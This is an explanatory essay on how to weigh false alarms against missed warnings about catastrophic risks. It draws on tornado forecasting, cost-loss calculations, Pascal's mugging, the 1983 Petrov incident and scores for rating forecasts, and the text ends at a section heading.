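# Weighing false alarms against misses when warning about catastrophic technologies

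## What counts as a false alarm, and what counts as a miss?

Scientists, officials and campaigners have warned that nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, industrial chemicals and artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale, and have called for action. Such a warning is a false alarm if the danger did not exist or was less serious than claimed. A miss is a harmful event that nobody warned about. Anyone can avoid false alarms by never warning, or avoid misses by always warning, so the difficulty is keeping both errors low at once. Weather services, psychologists and intelligence agencies have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with dangers that occur often enough to count, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

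### The four outcomes

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives an everyday example. Each morning a commuter looks out of the window and decides whether to cycle to work or drive, with driving as the precaution against rain. The look of the sky doesn't reliably predict rain, so either choice can turn out right or wrong, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
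|---|---|---|
| **The sky looks bad, so the commuter drives** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The sky looks fine, so the commuter cycles** | Miss | Correct silence |

CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives an example using an invented year of daily rain forecasts. The forecaster predicts rain on 120 days and is right on 82 of them, so the other 38 are false alarms. Rain also falls on 23 days when the forecaster predicted none, and these are the misses. On the remaining 222 days, the forecaster correctly predicts no rain. In total, 83% of the forecasts are correct, but a forecaster who never predicted rain would have scored 71%. If a disaster strikes on one day in a thousand, a forecaster who never warns of it will be right on 99.9% of days.

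The same table gives two more useful numbers, which have almost the same name. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed (38 out of 120, or 32%). The false alarm rate is the share of uneventful occasions on which the forecaster gave a warning (38 out of 260 dry days, or 15%). Even specialists confuse the two names. *False alarms and close calls* gives the "false alarm rate" of American tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, but this is the ratio, because it means that only about one warning in four came true. The journal *Weather and Forecasting* has printed a *Corrigendum* (2009) under the heading "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?"

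The gap between the false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio depends on the base rate, meaning how often the event happens in the class of situations considered. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real dangers and goes off on 1% of harmless occasions, which is its false alarm rate. If one in five of 100,000 occasions is dangerous, the detector produces 19,800 hits and 800 false alarms, so its false alarm ratio, the share of alarms that are false, is about 4%. If one in a thousand is dangerous, the same detector produces 99 hits and 999 false alarms, and the ratio is 91%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) described this problem in automated alarms for machine operators, where even a very sensitive detector with a very strict threshold often gives mostly false warnings because the dangerous condition is so rare. People who warn of rare events will usually have a high false alarm ratio, so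 the ratio alone is poor evidence that they are careless or hysterical.

### Where to draw the line

Warners can do little about the base rate, but they can choose their warning threshold, the probability of harm above which they give a warning.

Signal detection theory, the mathematical study of such choices, places all the evidence on a single scale, as the primer in *Beyond detection rate* explains. Harmless occasions mostly give low readings and dangerous ones high readings, but the bell curves for the two kinds of occasion overlap. The warner draws a line on the scale and warns when a reading is above it. Because a higher reading means that danger is more probable, the line also sets how probable danger must be before the warner warns. Wherever the line is drawn, some harmless occasions will fall above it and some dangerous ones below. The figures here are based on bell curves of equal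 width and give distances from the centre of the harmless curve in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread.

| Evidence | Line drawn at | Dangers missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (curves 1 apart) | 1.0 | 50% | 16% |
| Weak (curves 1 apart) | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| Better (curves 2 apart) | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |

When the evidence is weak, lowering the warning threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 cuts the miss rate from 50% to 31% but nearly doubles the false alarm rate, also to 31%. Better evidence moves the curves further apart, so the warner can halve both rates.

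American tornado forecasters have changed both in skill and in how much evidence they require before issuing a warning. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers warnings from 1986 to 2016. Forecasters gave advance warning of 26% of tornadoes in 1986 and 70% in 2011. In the early 1990s they became better at telling tornadic storms from others, most likely because of a new radar system. In the late 1990s they mainly began to warn on less evidence. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, there were calls to reduce false alarms. From 2012 the false alarm ratio fell, but the share of tornadoes with advance warning also fell, to about half. Brooks and Correia find that forecasters had raised their threshold for warning while their skill stayed the same. Warnings of severe thunderstorms,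 which had attracted no such complaints, hardly changed in 2012, which supports this interpretation.

Brooks and Correia estimated that, at the false alarm ratio of the time (about 0.75), lowering the ratio by one point reduced detection by roughly two points. Whether that trade was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and they knew of no work that had estimated this.

### When no disaster follows

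Anyone can check a rain forecast by evening, but warnings about larger dangers are rarely so easy to judge. Even so, people often take the absence of a disaster as proof that the warner was "crying wolf".

The shepherd boy in Aesop's fable had seen no wolf and lied to make the villagers run. People now also use "crying wolf" for warnings that were sincere. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) applies it to intelligence analysts, who are blamed for failing to warn when they are too cautious and accused of "crying wolf" when they are too aggressive. This broader use is somewhat misleading, because villagers who discover that the boy lied have learned something about him, but if he was honest and they find no wolf, they may have learned only that no wolf came that night.

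A warning can be correct even if nothing happens, because the warner may have claimed only a small probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf, and the villagers find nothing and call him an alarmist. By the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. If the chance was 5% every time and the nights were independent, twenty warnings in a row would still pass without a wolf 36% of the time. Davis quotes a senior policy official's view that most potentially devastating threats look unlikely at first, so anyone who waits until a threat looks likely will tend to warn late.

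A reader of the parable fairly objected, though, that saying "there is a 5% chance of a wolf" is different from shouting "wolf!" whenever the chance exceeds 5%, even if the belief behind it is the same. The shout will usually be untrue, and villagers can reasonably come to treat it like an oversensitive car alarm. Someone could also abuse the stated probability by always saying 5%, since no single quiet night can refute it, although a long run of them can. If the 5% were right, a hundred warnings in a row without a wolf would happen about 0.6% of the time, so after that many the villagers may reasonably conclude that the boy's number was too high.

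Luck also makes single cases harder to classify. Researchers writing for PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, define a near miss as an event in which someone had real reason to expect disaster and escaped by chance, as when a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city. People can take such an escape as proof that the threat was serious or that there was no threat. *False alarms and close calls* argues that the standard scores for weather warnings misstate the number of real false alarms, and a simple yes-or-no table works worst for close calls of this kind.

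People may also have averted a real danger. *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as exaggerated predictions of a disaster that never came. One reason it never came is that governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and cut the chemicals that destroy ozone. The post concludes that prophets who are more widely believed beforehand get less credit afterwards.

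Someone who warns of a danger that never arrives can almost always claim that it was averted, so that claim needs its own evidence. Such evidence exists for the ozone layer. The UN's weather agency, WMO, attributes the low ozone loss of 2024 partly to natural variation and credits international action with the long-term recovery. It is right to separate the two, because one good year would prove little. Comparing the prepared with the unprepared can also help. The Daily Omnivore's *Preparedness Paradox* gives the example of two Japanese nuclear plants in the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre but came through because its owners had prepared, while Fukushima Daiichi, whose owners had prepared less, suffered heavy damage. Anyone looking at Onagawa alone might have thought the precautions were a waste. People still argue over whether the millennium bug, a date fault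 that programmers repaired before the year 2000, was also an averted danger.

Finally, the time may not be up. The ozone layer, for example, should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world if current policies stay in place, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. A warning about something that slow can remain unresolved for longer than a career, but the quiet years still count as evidence. Suppose someone warns of a 50% chance of disaster within twenty years, spread evenly over the period. After ten quiet years, the chance that the disaster is still to come has fallen to one in three (25 of the original 100 chances have been ruled out, and 25 of the remaining 75 are disasters in the second decade). The warning is weaker but has not been shown false. If the warner never gave a date, this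 calculation is impossible, which is a fault in the warning.

### Warnings, forecasts and warnings that nobody heeded

"A 30% chance of rain" is a forecast, while "Take the car" is closer to a warning because it asks the listener to do something. Intelligence analysts include this request in their definition of a warning. Gilmour, in the *Journal of Intelligence, Conflict, and Warfare*, adopts Gentry and Gordon's (2019) definition, under which a strategic warning both tells national leaders of a possible major event and recommends that they consider acting on it. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* adds that warning people also shifts some responsibility onto them, which they may not have asked for, and that they may suspect the authorities of trying to avoid blame.

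A warning can therefore be wrong even when the forecast behind it is right. Someone may be right that a danger has a 2% chance and still be wrong to demand an expensive precaution against it. A warning can also succeed without an accurate forecast. Davis reports one reform group's proposal to judge warning more by whether the country was at an appropriate level of readiness than by whether the particular attack came as a surprise.

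A warning can also be correct and still fail because no one acts on it, but that is not a miss by the warner. The Korean War shows how easily the two are confused. Davis lists the 1950 attack on South Korea among the major surprises, which he equates with failures to warn effectively. But in *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002), who spent decades as a warning analyst for the US government, recalls a meeting at which someone said that analysts who tracked lists of telltale preparations had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention. A newcomer replied that they could not have done a very good job, because no one had believed them. Grabo was defending a method she had practised, so the claim of a good record deserves some caution. But if it is right, better listening or better persuasion would have helped in 1950, and more spies would not have helped much.

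Grabo holds that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker, who must know that he has been warned. That is a good rule for analysts but a poor one for counting misses, because it treats a policymaker's failure to read a memo as the analyst's failure to warn. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, keep the stages separate, asking why officials notice and accept some warnings of war but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to a first-hand account in The Cipher Brief, American intelligence identified the likely invasion and its timing, said so in public and sent the CIA director to Moscow, yet the policy response fell short of the warning. That judgement of the response is one participant's, but the case cannot be counted as a miss.

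A warning should count as a hit only if it comes early enough for people to use it. Until October 2007, however, the US Weather Service officially counted a tornado warning as a hit even if forecasters issued it after the tornado had formed, as long as the tornado had not yet ended. Brooks and Correia point out that under this rule, a service that never warned in advance but issued a warning during every tornado would have had a perfect detection score.

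### What is different about catastrophic technologies

Tornado forecasters get enough cases each year to tell skill from luck. There is no comparable series of nuclear wars or engineered plagues, and people dispute which situations are similar enough to a new technology to provide a base rate. It is even harder to count the times when someone considered giving a warning and was right not to. Even for tornadoes, Brooks and Correia had to assume that one in ten of the situations forecasters considered produced a tornado, and they call that figure arbitrary. No one can list all the inventions about which a sensible person considered raising the alarm and rightly kept quiet. Without that count, critics can't calculate the false alarm rate, so they use the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false, which looks bad for anyone who warns of rare events. Successful warnings can also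 go unrecorded. Davis notes that neither the CIA's analysis directorate nor its critics keep a tally of them.

The same situation also doesn't recur. After a government reacts to a new weapon, the next one arrives in a changed world, so a warner cannot try a lower threshold for warning and compare the results. When a warning concerns events decades away, the people who gave it and those who scoffed at it may both be gone before the predicted date.

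Extinction is the limiting case. Some people feared that collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, and their fear prompted a detailed technical report. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* argues against taking reassurance from how long the Earth has lasted, because observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) treats the resulting overconfidence as measurable. To illustrate, suppose catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 inhabited worlds and leaves survivors on only 50 of them. Historians would then remain on 550 worlds, 50 of which had a catastrophe, so their combined records would lead them to estimate the risk at about 9% when it was really 50%.

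The distortion shrinks as the share of survivors grows, so it matters little for an accident or a war that most people survive. It is complete for a danger that would kill everyone, because no one would be left to record a correct warning as a hit.

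## How many false alarms is one miss worth?

A miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, so it can make sense to put up with several false alarms to avoid one miss. The acceptable number depends on how much protection costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a town is deciding whether to protect itself against a flood that has probability p. Protection costs C. An unprotected town loses L if the flood comes, and protection would prevent a share e of that loss.

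If the town does nothing, its expected cost is p × L. If it protects itself, it pays C for certain and may still suffer whatever part of the loss protection can't prevent, so its expected cost is C + p × (1 − e) × L. Protection is the cheaper choice when

p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (e × L).

The right side of the second version is the cost-loss ratio, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. The town should act when the probability of a flood is higher than this ratio.

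If L is 100 times C and protection works perfectly (e = 1), the threshold is 1%. If protection would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 2%, and if it would prevent only a tenth, the threshold rises to 10%. So a person can accept everything a warner says about the danger and still reasonably refuse to act, because the proposed precaution would prevent too little of the loss.

With the same figures, each false alarm wastes C. A miss is 99C worse than a hit, because the town loses 100C when it could have spent C. So 99 false alarms do as much harm as one miss. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, gives this figure in an example about wolves and sheep, and argues that people have become far too afraid of raising even one false alarm. But 99 is the break-even point, so villagers who ran out 100 times and met one wolf would have done just as well to stay at home every time.

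Most warners who use a 1% threshold should have a better record than that, because some of their warnings will be about dangers with a 20% or 80% chance of happening. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work out a simple case in which a forecaster's probabilities are accurate and every value from 0 to 100% comes up equally often. With a 1% threshold, about half of that forecaster's warnings would be false. For a rare danger, the share of false warnings would be higher, since most warnings would be only just above the threshold.

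Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the rule's use in weather forecasting back to 1922 and collects some cost-loss ratios from real businesses, including 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for orchards and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same calculation to the body's defences. If running from a possible lion uses 100 calories and an attack would do harm equal to 10,000, an animal should run whenever a noise has more than a 1% chance of being a lion. On this view, many panic attacks are the normal false alarms of a useful system. Nesse's figure of 99% false alarms holds only for noises exactly at the 1% threshold.

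Richardson points out that the rule assumes a decision-maker who cares only about long-run average expense. That assumption fits a raisin grower, who faces the same choice every season, better than a town that one flood would ruin, because the town may never get the later seasons over which to average. People who fear ruin more than a series of small losses, as most buyers of insurance do, have reason to act at a probability somewhat below the cost-loss ratio.

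### When the listeners have less to lose

One reply to Grace is that the shepherd isn't the only person involved, and his neighbours can be right to ignore him even when nobody has lied or reasoned badly. Suppose a wolf would do the shepherd 100 times as much harm as shouting a warning does, but would do his neighbours only ten times as much harm as running to help does. If he shouts whenever the chance of a wolf is 5%, the harm he can expect to avoid is five times the harm of shouting, so he is right to shout. His neighbours can expect to avoid only half the harm of running to help, so they are right to stay at home. They should ignore any warning given when the chance is below 10%, and if he gives all his warnings at 5%, they should ignore all of them, including the one that turns out to be correct.

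Roulston and Smith also reach a threshold of 10% for the fable, by comparing the cost of an hour's work by six villagers ($60) with the value of three sheep ($600). At that threshold, as many as nine shouts in ten could be false and responding would still be worthwhile. Aesop's villagers gave up after two or three false alarms, and Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to think them more rational than they were. But the villagers may have had fewer sheep to lose, which would have made a higher threshold rational.

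A single yes-or-no alarm can't suit people whose ratios differ this much. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead in the northern hemisphere during the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 30% gained up to 40% of what perfect forecasts would have been worth to them. Users with a ratio below 20%, who would have included the raisin growers and orchard owners, gained nothing. Forecasts that gave a probability were worth more to every user, because each could set their own threshold.

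Stating the probability would let the neighbours decide correctly for themselves, but it wouldn't save the shepherd's flock. He would have to pay them to come. If a trip costs a neighbour $10 and saves her $5 on average, a payment of more than $5 makes it worthwhile for her.

The same split can work the other way with a new technology. A company that delays a product pays for the delay, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from an accident. The company's own cost-loss ratio may therefore be high enough for it to ignore a warning that would be worth heeding if everyone's losses counted. So the neighbours' reply correctly describes what listeners will do, but it doesn't settle what they ought to do when their choice affects other people.

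### Adding the cost of lost credibility

So far, the only harm counted from a false alarm is the wasted protection. A false alarm may also make people less willing to respond next time. To see how much this could matter, we can keep L = 100C and full protection, and assume that one false alarm makes people ten percentage points less likely to respond to warnings for the next 30 years and that the danger has a 1% chance of arriving in any year.

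Over 30 years the expected number of dangerous events is 30 × 1%, or 0.3. At each one, the chance that people fail to respond is ten points higher than it would have been, and failing to respond costs them 100C (leaving aside the small sum they save by not protecting themselves). The expected cost of the lost credibility is therefore

0.3 × 0.1 × 100C = 3C.

A false alarm now costs 4C in total. A warning is worth giving when the expected benefit of a hit is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

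p × 99C > (1 − p) × 4C, which gives p > 4 ÷ 103, or about 3.9%.

The threshold has almost quadrupled, and one miss is now worth about 25 false alarms, down from 99. The result depends heavily on how much trust is lost and for how long.

| Effect of one false alarm on later responses | Added cost | Threshold | False alarms worth one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 99 |
| 10 points lower for 3 years | 0.3C | 1.3% | 76 |
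| 10 points lower for 30 years | 3C | 3.9% | 25 |
| 30 points lower for 30 years | 9C | 9.2% | 10 |

This result depends mostly on the assumption that people remember a false alarm for 30 years. If they forget it within three years, credibility hardly changes the decision. Only measurement can show how large the cry-wolf effect is and how quickly it fades.

A miss may also damage trust, but this barely changes the threshold. If a miss also does 3C of damage to credibility, the threshold falls only from 3.9% to 3.8%, because at such low probabilities staying silent seldom leads to a miss. The figure of 25 makes sense only if the false alarms are spread over much longer than 30 years. At ten points each, ten false alarms within 30 years would reduce the response from 100% to zero.

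Under the simple rule, the threshold falls towards zero as L grows. With the 30-year assumption, it can't fall below about 2.9%, because the warner may later need the same credibility against an equally large danger. This floor disappears if the present danger is much worse than later ones. If the present loss would be 10,000C and later losses only 100C each, the threshold is about 0.04%, and staying quiet to save credibility for later is a poor choice.

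Roulston and Smith studied the same problem with a model in which people respond more readily to a warner who sets a higher threshold. In one version, with a cost-loss ratio of 1%, about 40% of people respond if the warner uses a 1% threshold and about 79% if the threshold is 30%. The higher threshold cuts the expected cost by more than half, but in this version the forecaster can often be highly confident. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, choosing the best threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5%, because the warner is seldom certain enough to issue a warning.

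The model might help explain why the UK Met Office was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, far above any plausible cost-loss ratio. But Roulston and Smith assumed the relation between threshold and response, which they say researchers understand poorly.

### When the stakes have no limit

If L can be as large as the warner likes, any probability above zero will pass the test. Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager has this form. If there is some chance that God exists, and belief would bring an infinite reward, believing is worth any finite sacrifice.

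Pascal's mugging gets a similar result without infinite stakes. In the original version, by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim hands over five dollars. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue in which the victim values 2,000 happy days twice as much as 1,000, and so on without limit. If the victim thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the threat is real, the mugger need only threaten harm worth more than five trillion dollars to make handing over the money worthwhile. If the victim then lowers the probability, the mugger can raise the threat. A campaigner could likewise make up for a low probability by claiming a larger death toll.

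One answer is that nobody has an unlimited budget, and paying for one precaution makes the next harder to afford. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with two catastrophes, each certain to happen unless society averts it and each able to halve future consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. Starting from 100, society has these choices:

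| | Consumption now | Consumption later |
|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 100 | 25 |
| Avert one | 65 | 32.5 |
| Avert both | 42 | 42 |

The measure of welfare used here treats a given loss as worse the poorer people are. By this measure, averting one catastrophe is best, then averting both, then averting neither. Yet each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own, because society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert one catastrophe but would have to give up only 35%. After paying for the first, it would give up only 33% of what remained to avert the second, which is less than the 35% required. A government that acted on every warning that passed the cost-loss test could therefore end up worse off than one that chose among them.

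A limited budget caps what the mugger can take, but it isn't a reason to give him nothing. Anyone who ranked threats by probability times loss, with no limit on the loss, would still put his threat first.

Rival warnings weaken his claim more. A second mugger might threaten an even larger massacre if the victim pays the first, just as a rival god might punish people for believing in Pascal's. With real technologies, too, both acting and not acting might lead to catastrophe. Suppose someone argues that burning fossil fuels might lead to human extinction, so the world must cut them drastically whatever the consequences. Someone else can argue that drastic cuts might lead to economic collapse, then nuclear war, then a nuclear winter that kills everyone. If any possibility of extinction is enough to require action, the world must both make the cuts and avoid them. Versions of the precautionary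 principle that require action against any possible catastrophe have the same problem.

The risk of catastrophe from inaction and the risk of an equally bad one from the precaution cancel out only if they are equally probable, and usually some evidence suggests which is more likely. If inaction carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and the precaution carries a 0.1% chance, taking the precaution reduces the risk by 1.9 percentage points. This calculation works only if the losses are finite and the probabilities rest on evidence. The mugger offers no evidence, and his victim has no more reason to fear refusing than paying. A warning is different when good evidence supports a 1% chance of a loss 100 times the cost of protection, and orchard owners act on similar odds.

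### When the response is the danger

In the flood example, a false alarm could at worst waste some money. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, and then of four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, judged that the report was false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and after several minutes ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors about the report at the time. Soviet leaders might have reacted badly to a report of an attack. They had feared a surprise American strike since 1981, and less than four weeks earlier their forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people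 on board. Nobody knows how likely they would have been to launch if Petrov had reported the attack as real.

The simple rule doesn't fit this case, because it treats the cost of responding as the same whether or not the danger is real. Launching missiles during a real attack would add to a war that had already begun. Launching them after a false alarm would start one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that starting a nuclear war by mistake costs L, the same as suffering an attack, and that launching during a real attack would prevent a tenth of L by destroying some missiles still on the ground. Then launching makes sense only if

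p × 0.1L > (1 − p) × L, which gives p > 91%.

With these numbers, one false alarm does as much harm as ten misses. Defenders of nuclear retaliation would reply that its main purpose is to deter an attack. Deterrence may justify having the missiles, but it is a poor reason to fire them in response to a doubtful report.

Petrov could also wait for more evidence, an option the rule leaves out. Waiting is attractive when the response can't be undone, although he had only minutes.

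An alarm that does almost no harm in itself can provoke a very harmful response, as when warnings about Iraqi weapons helped lead to the invasion of 2003. A warner who can't control the response should count its likely harm as part of the harm of a false alarm. The case for tolerating many false alarms is strongest for small, reversible precautions, such as extra tests or a short delay, and it weakens as the proposed response becomes more drastic.

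### How people weigh the two errors

People can use the cost-loss rule to decide what to do once they know how probable a danger is. Before that, someone has to choose an alarm, knowing only how often the danger occurs and how often the alarm makes each kind of error. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) tested how well people make this choice.

A laboratory experiment at the University of Arkansas had 207 participants, most of them students. Each participant had $25 and stood to lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball, unless they had paid $5 for protection. They knew the chance of a black ball, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% in the rounds with an alarm. The alarm was a hint from a cartoon gremlin, picked at random from a group whose make-up the participants also knew. Each gremlin either told the truth, always said "black" or always said "white". More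 gremlins of the "black" kind meant more false alarms, and more of the "white" kind meant more misses. Participants then said how much they would pay for a hint, up to $5, under rules that made it best to answer truthfully.

With a loss only four times the cost of protection, the right price depends strongly on the base rate. When black balls are rare, most draws are harmless, so the false alarm rate should matter more. The formula that Ugarov and colleagues use for a person who cares only about average winnings gives these reductions in the value of a useful alarm:

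| Chance of a black ball | 10 points more on the false alarm rate | 10 points more on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 cents | 15 cents |
| 20% | 40 cents | 30 cents |
| 30% | 35 cents | 45 cents |
| 50% | 25 cents | 75 cents |

The participants behaved as if the two columns were the same, lowering the price they offered by nearly equal amounts for either error at every base rate. When black balls were rare (10% or 20%), they overpaid by an average of 61 cents for alarms that sometimes went off falsely but never missed.

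Ugarov and colleagues found that attitudes to risk and difficulty in working out probabilities explained only part of the pattern. They conclude that many people noticed how many gremlins were dishonest but ignored which way they lied. In written comments, 70 of 206 participants explained their protection choices by the number or presence of dishonest gremlins.

A separate task supports this. If a group contains honest gremlins and ones that always say "black", only an honest gremlin can say "white", so a "white" hint must be true and protection is a waste of money. After that hint, 28% of participants still bought protection, compared with 5% when every gremlin was honest.

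Weighing the false alarm rate and the miss rate equally gives the right answer when the base rate equals the cost-loss ratio, for example when a danger has a 1% chance and would cost 100 times as much as protection. If the chance is 0.1% and the costs stay the same, a percentage point on the false alarm rate matters about ten times as much as one on the miss rate. People who still weigh the two rates equally will tend to choose an alarm that goes off too often.

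Ugarov and colleagues suspect that people who buy an oversensitive alarm may later stop listening to it, but their experiment didn't test this because participants never had to live with the alarms they chose. They mention the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a gas blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. A technician said the rig's general alarm had been off because managers didn't want false alarms waking people at three in the morning.

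## How should a record of warnings be scored?

In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began forecasting whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. Over three months he made 2,803 forecasts.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley measured his success by the share of his forecasts that were correct, which was 96.6%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the argument that followed. Within two months a critic, G. K. Gilbert, replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%. Finley did have some skill, though. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 28 were right, compared with about two if he had made them at random. A useful score has to rank Finley above someone who never warns.

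### Yes-or-no warnings

Gilbert suggested counting only the occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, and asking what share of them were hits. Finley's score is 28 ÷ (28 + 72 + 23), or 0.23. Meteorologists now call this measure the critical success index. It ignores Finley's 2,680 correct forecasts of "no tornado", so someone who never warns scores zero. Gilbert was still dissatisfied, because the index tends to be higher for common events than for rare ones. Finley's forecasts of "no tornado", for example, score 0.97 by the same formula.

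Later that year the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed taking the hit rate, which is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, and subtracting the false alarm rate:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52

A perfect forecaster scores 1 under Peirce's method. A forecaster who always warns or never warns scores 0, and one who warns at random scores 0 on average. Peirce derived the score by imagining that two forecasters shared the job, one infallible and the other guessing. Finley's results match what the pair would produce if the infallible one made 52% of the forecasts.

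The philosophers Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that Peirce's score is the only existing one suited to events that are both rare and severe. One of their three requirements is that a score give no credit for success by chance, which rules out plain accuracy. Another is that it judge the forecasts against the events, not the events against the forecasts. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, he has to change the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the detective has to change the notes. Forecasters are like the detective, so the score should measure what share of the tornadoes and what share of the quiet occasions Finley forecast correctly,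 not what share of his warnings came true.

Their last requirement is that a miss should count for more than a false alarm. Under Peirce's score each extra miss would have cost Finley 1/51 of a point and each extra false alarm 1/2,752, so one miss counted as much as 54 false alarms. Ebert and Milne compare two invented forecasters who each have five hits, 500 correct silences and six errors. The one with five false alarms and one miss scores 0.823, and the one with one false alarm and five misses scores 0.498. (The comparison is slightly awkward, because the first forecaster faced six dangerous occasions and the second faced ten.)

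The choice of score can change what forecasters do. One method of avalanche forecasting looks up the past days most like today and predicts an avalanche if at least k of them had one. Peirce's score is highest when k is 2 in Swiss data and 3 in Scottish data. The Heidke score, which treats false alarms and misses alike, is highest when k is 3 in the Swiss data and 5 in the Scottish data. Judged on accuracy alone, the Swiss forecasters would have done best by never predicting an avalanche.

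A serious weakness of Peirce's score is that its weights depend only on how rare the event is. The figure of 54 is the number of quiet occasions divided by the number of tornadoes, and it doesn't reflect how much damage a tornado does or what a warning costs. For a danger that strikes on one occasion in a million, a miss would count as much as about a million false alarms, even if the danger were minor. The score gives the two error rates equal weight, as the participants in the gremlin experiment did. Equal weighting is right only when the base rate equals the cost-loss ratio. Ebert and Milne concede that the score's weighting becomes a fault when a severe event is common.

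These weights also favour people who warn often. Suppose a rival had issued 1,123 warnings and caught all 51 tornadoes. About 95% of those warnings would have been false, yet the rival would have scored 0.61 against Finley's 0.52. Ebert and Milne accept that the score encourages extra warnings and consider this a merit when the events are severe, but they leave open how many warnings are too many.

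Peirce's score also needs a count of correct silences. If Finley's record had contained ten times as many quiet occasions and the same 72 false alarms, his false alarm rate would have fallen to 0.3%. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* points out that the score approaches the plain hit rate when events are rare. New technologies have no agreed count of quiet occasions, so a critic could make the false alarms matter a lot or hardly at all by choosing which occasions to count. The critical success index doesn't need this number. Ebert and Milne allow that scores of its kind may be useful when the number of correct silences is unknown, which they think is unusual for natural hazards. But without that number, a critic can't work out how many hits to expect by luck.

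The score should also account for how broad each warning is. A warning for a small area is more informative than one for a large area, but it is also more likely to be false because it concerns a rarer event. In 1887 the head of the Signal Corps thought tornado tracks were so narrow that forecasting a tornado for a whole county would do more harm than the tornado, even if the forecast were certain. Similarly, predicting a serious laboratory accident somewhere in the world within fifty years is much easier than predicting the laboratory and the year, so comparing hit rates would be unfair to a warner who makes the more specific prediction.

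The share of warnings that come true is useful to listeners, although Ebert and Milne reject it as a measure of skill. Someone who hears a siren wants to know how likely a tornado is now that the siren has sounded, and the hit rate doesn't measure that.

### Giving each outcome a value

Peirce's short paper contained another idea, which deals with the problem of weights directly. He gave each hit a profit and each false alarm a loss, and worked out the average:

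value = (profit × hits − loss × false alarms) ÷ number of forecasts

Under the cost-loss rule, a false alarm wastes C, the cost of protection, and a hit saves L − C. The table applies this rule to all of Finley's forecasts, assuming that people heed every warning and that protection works perfectly. The totals are in multiples of C.

| Loss from an unprotected tornado | Following Finley | Always taking precautions | Never taking precautions |
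|---|---|---|---|
| 2C | −44 | −2,701 | 0 |
| 20C | 460 | −1,783 | 0 |
| 100C | 2,700 | 2,297 | 0 |
| 200C | 5,500 | 7,397 | 0 |

Finley's forecasts were worth following for people whose possible loss was between about 4 and 118 times the cost of protection. People below that range should have ignored the forecasts, and people above it should have taken precautions all the time. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, also distinguishes skill from value, and adds that Finley's skill doesn't show that his forecasts were of value to anyone.

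Medical researchers now use a version of Peirce's formula, called net benefit, to compare diagnostic tests. The user has to supply the profit and the loss, but *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes that nobody can measure them in most medical applications. They are at least as hard to measure for a catastrophe. A critic can still try several values, as in the table, to see which ones make the warner worth listening to.

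### Warnings that state a probability

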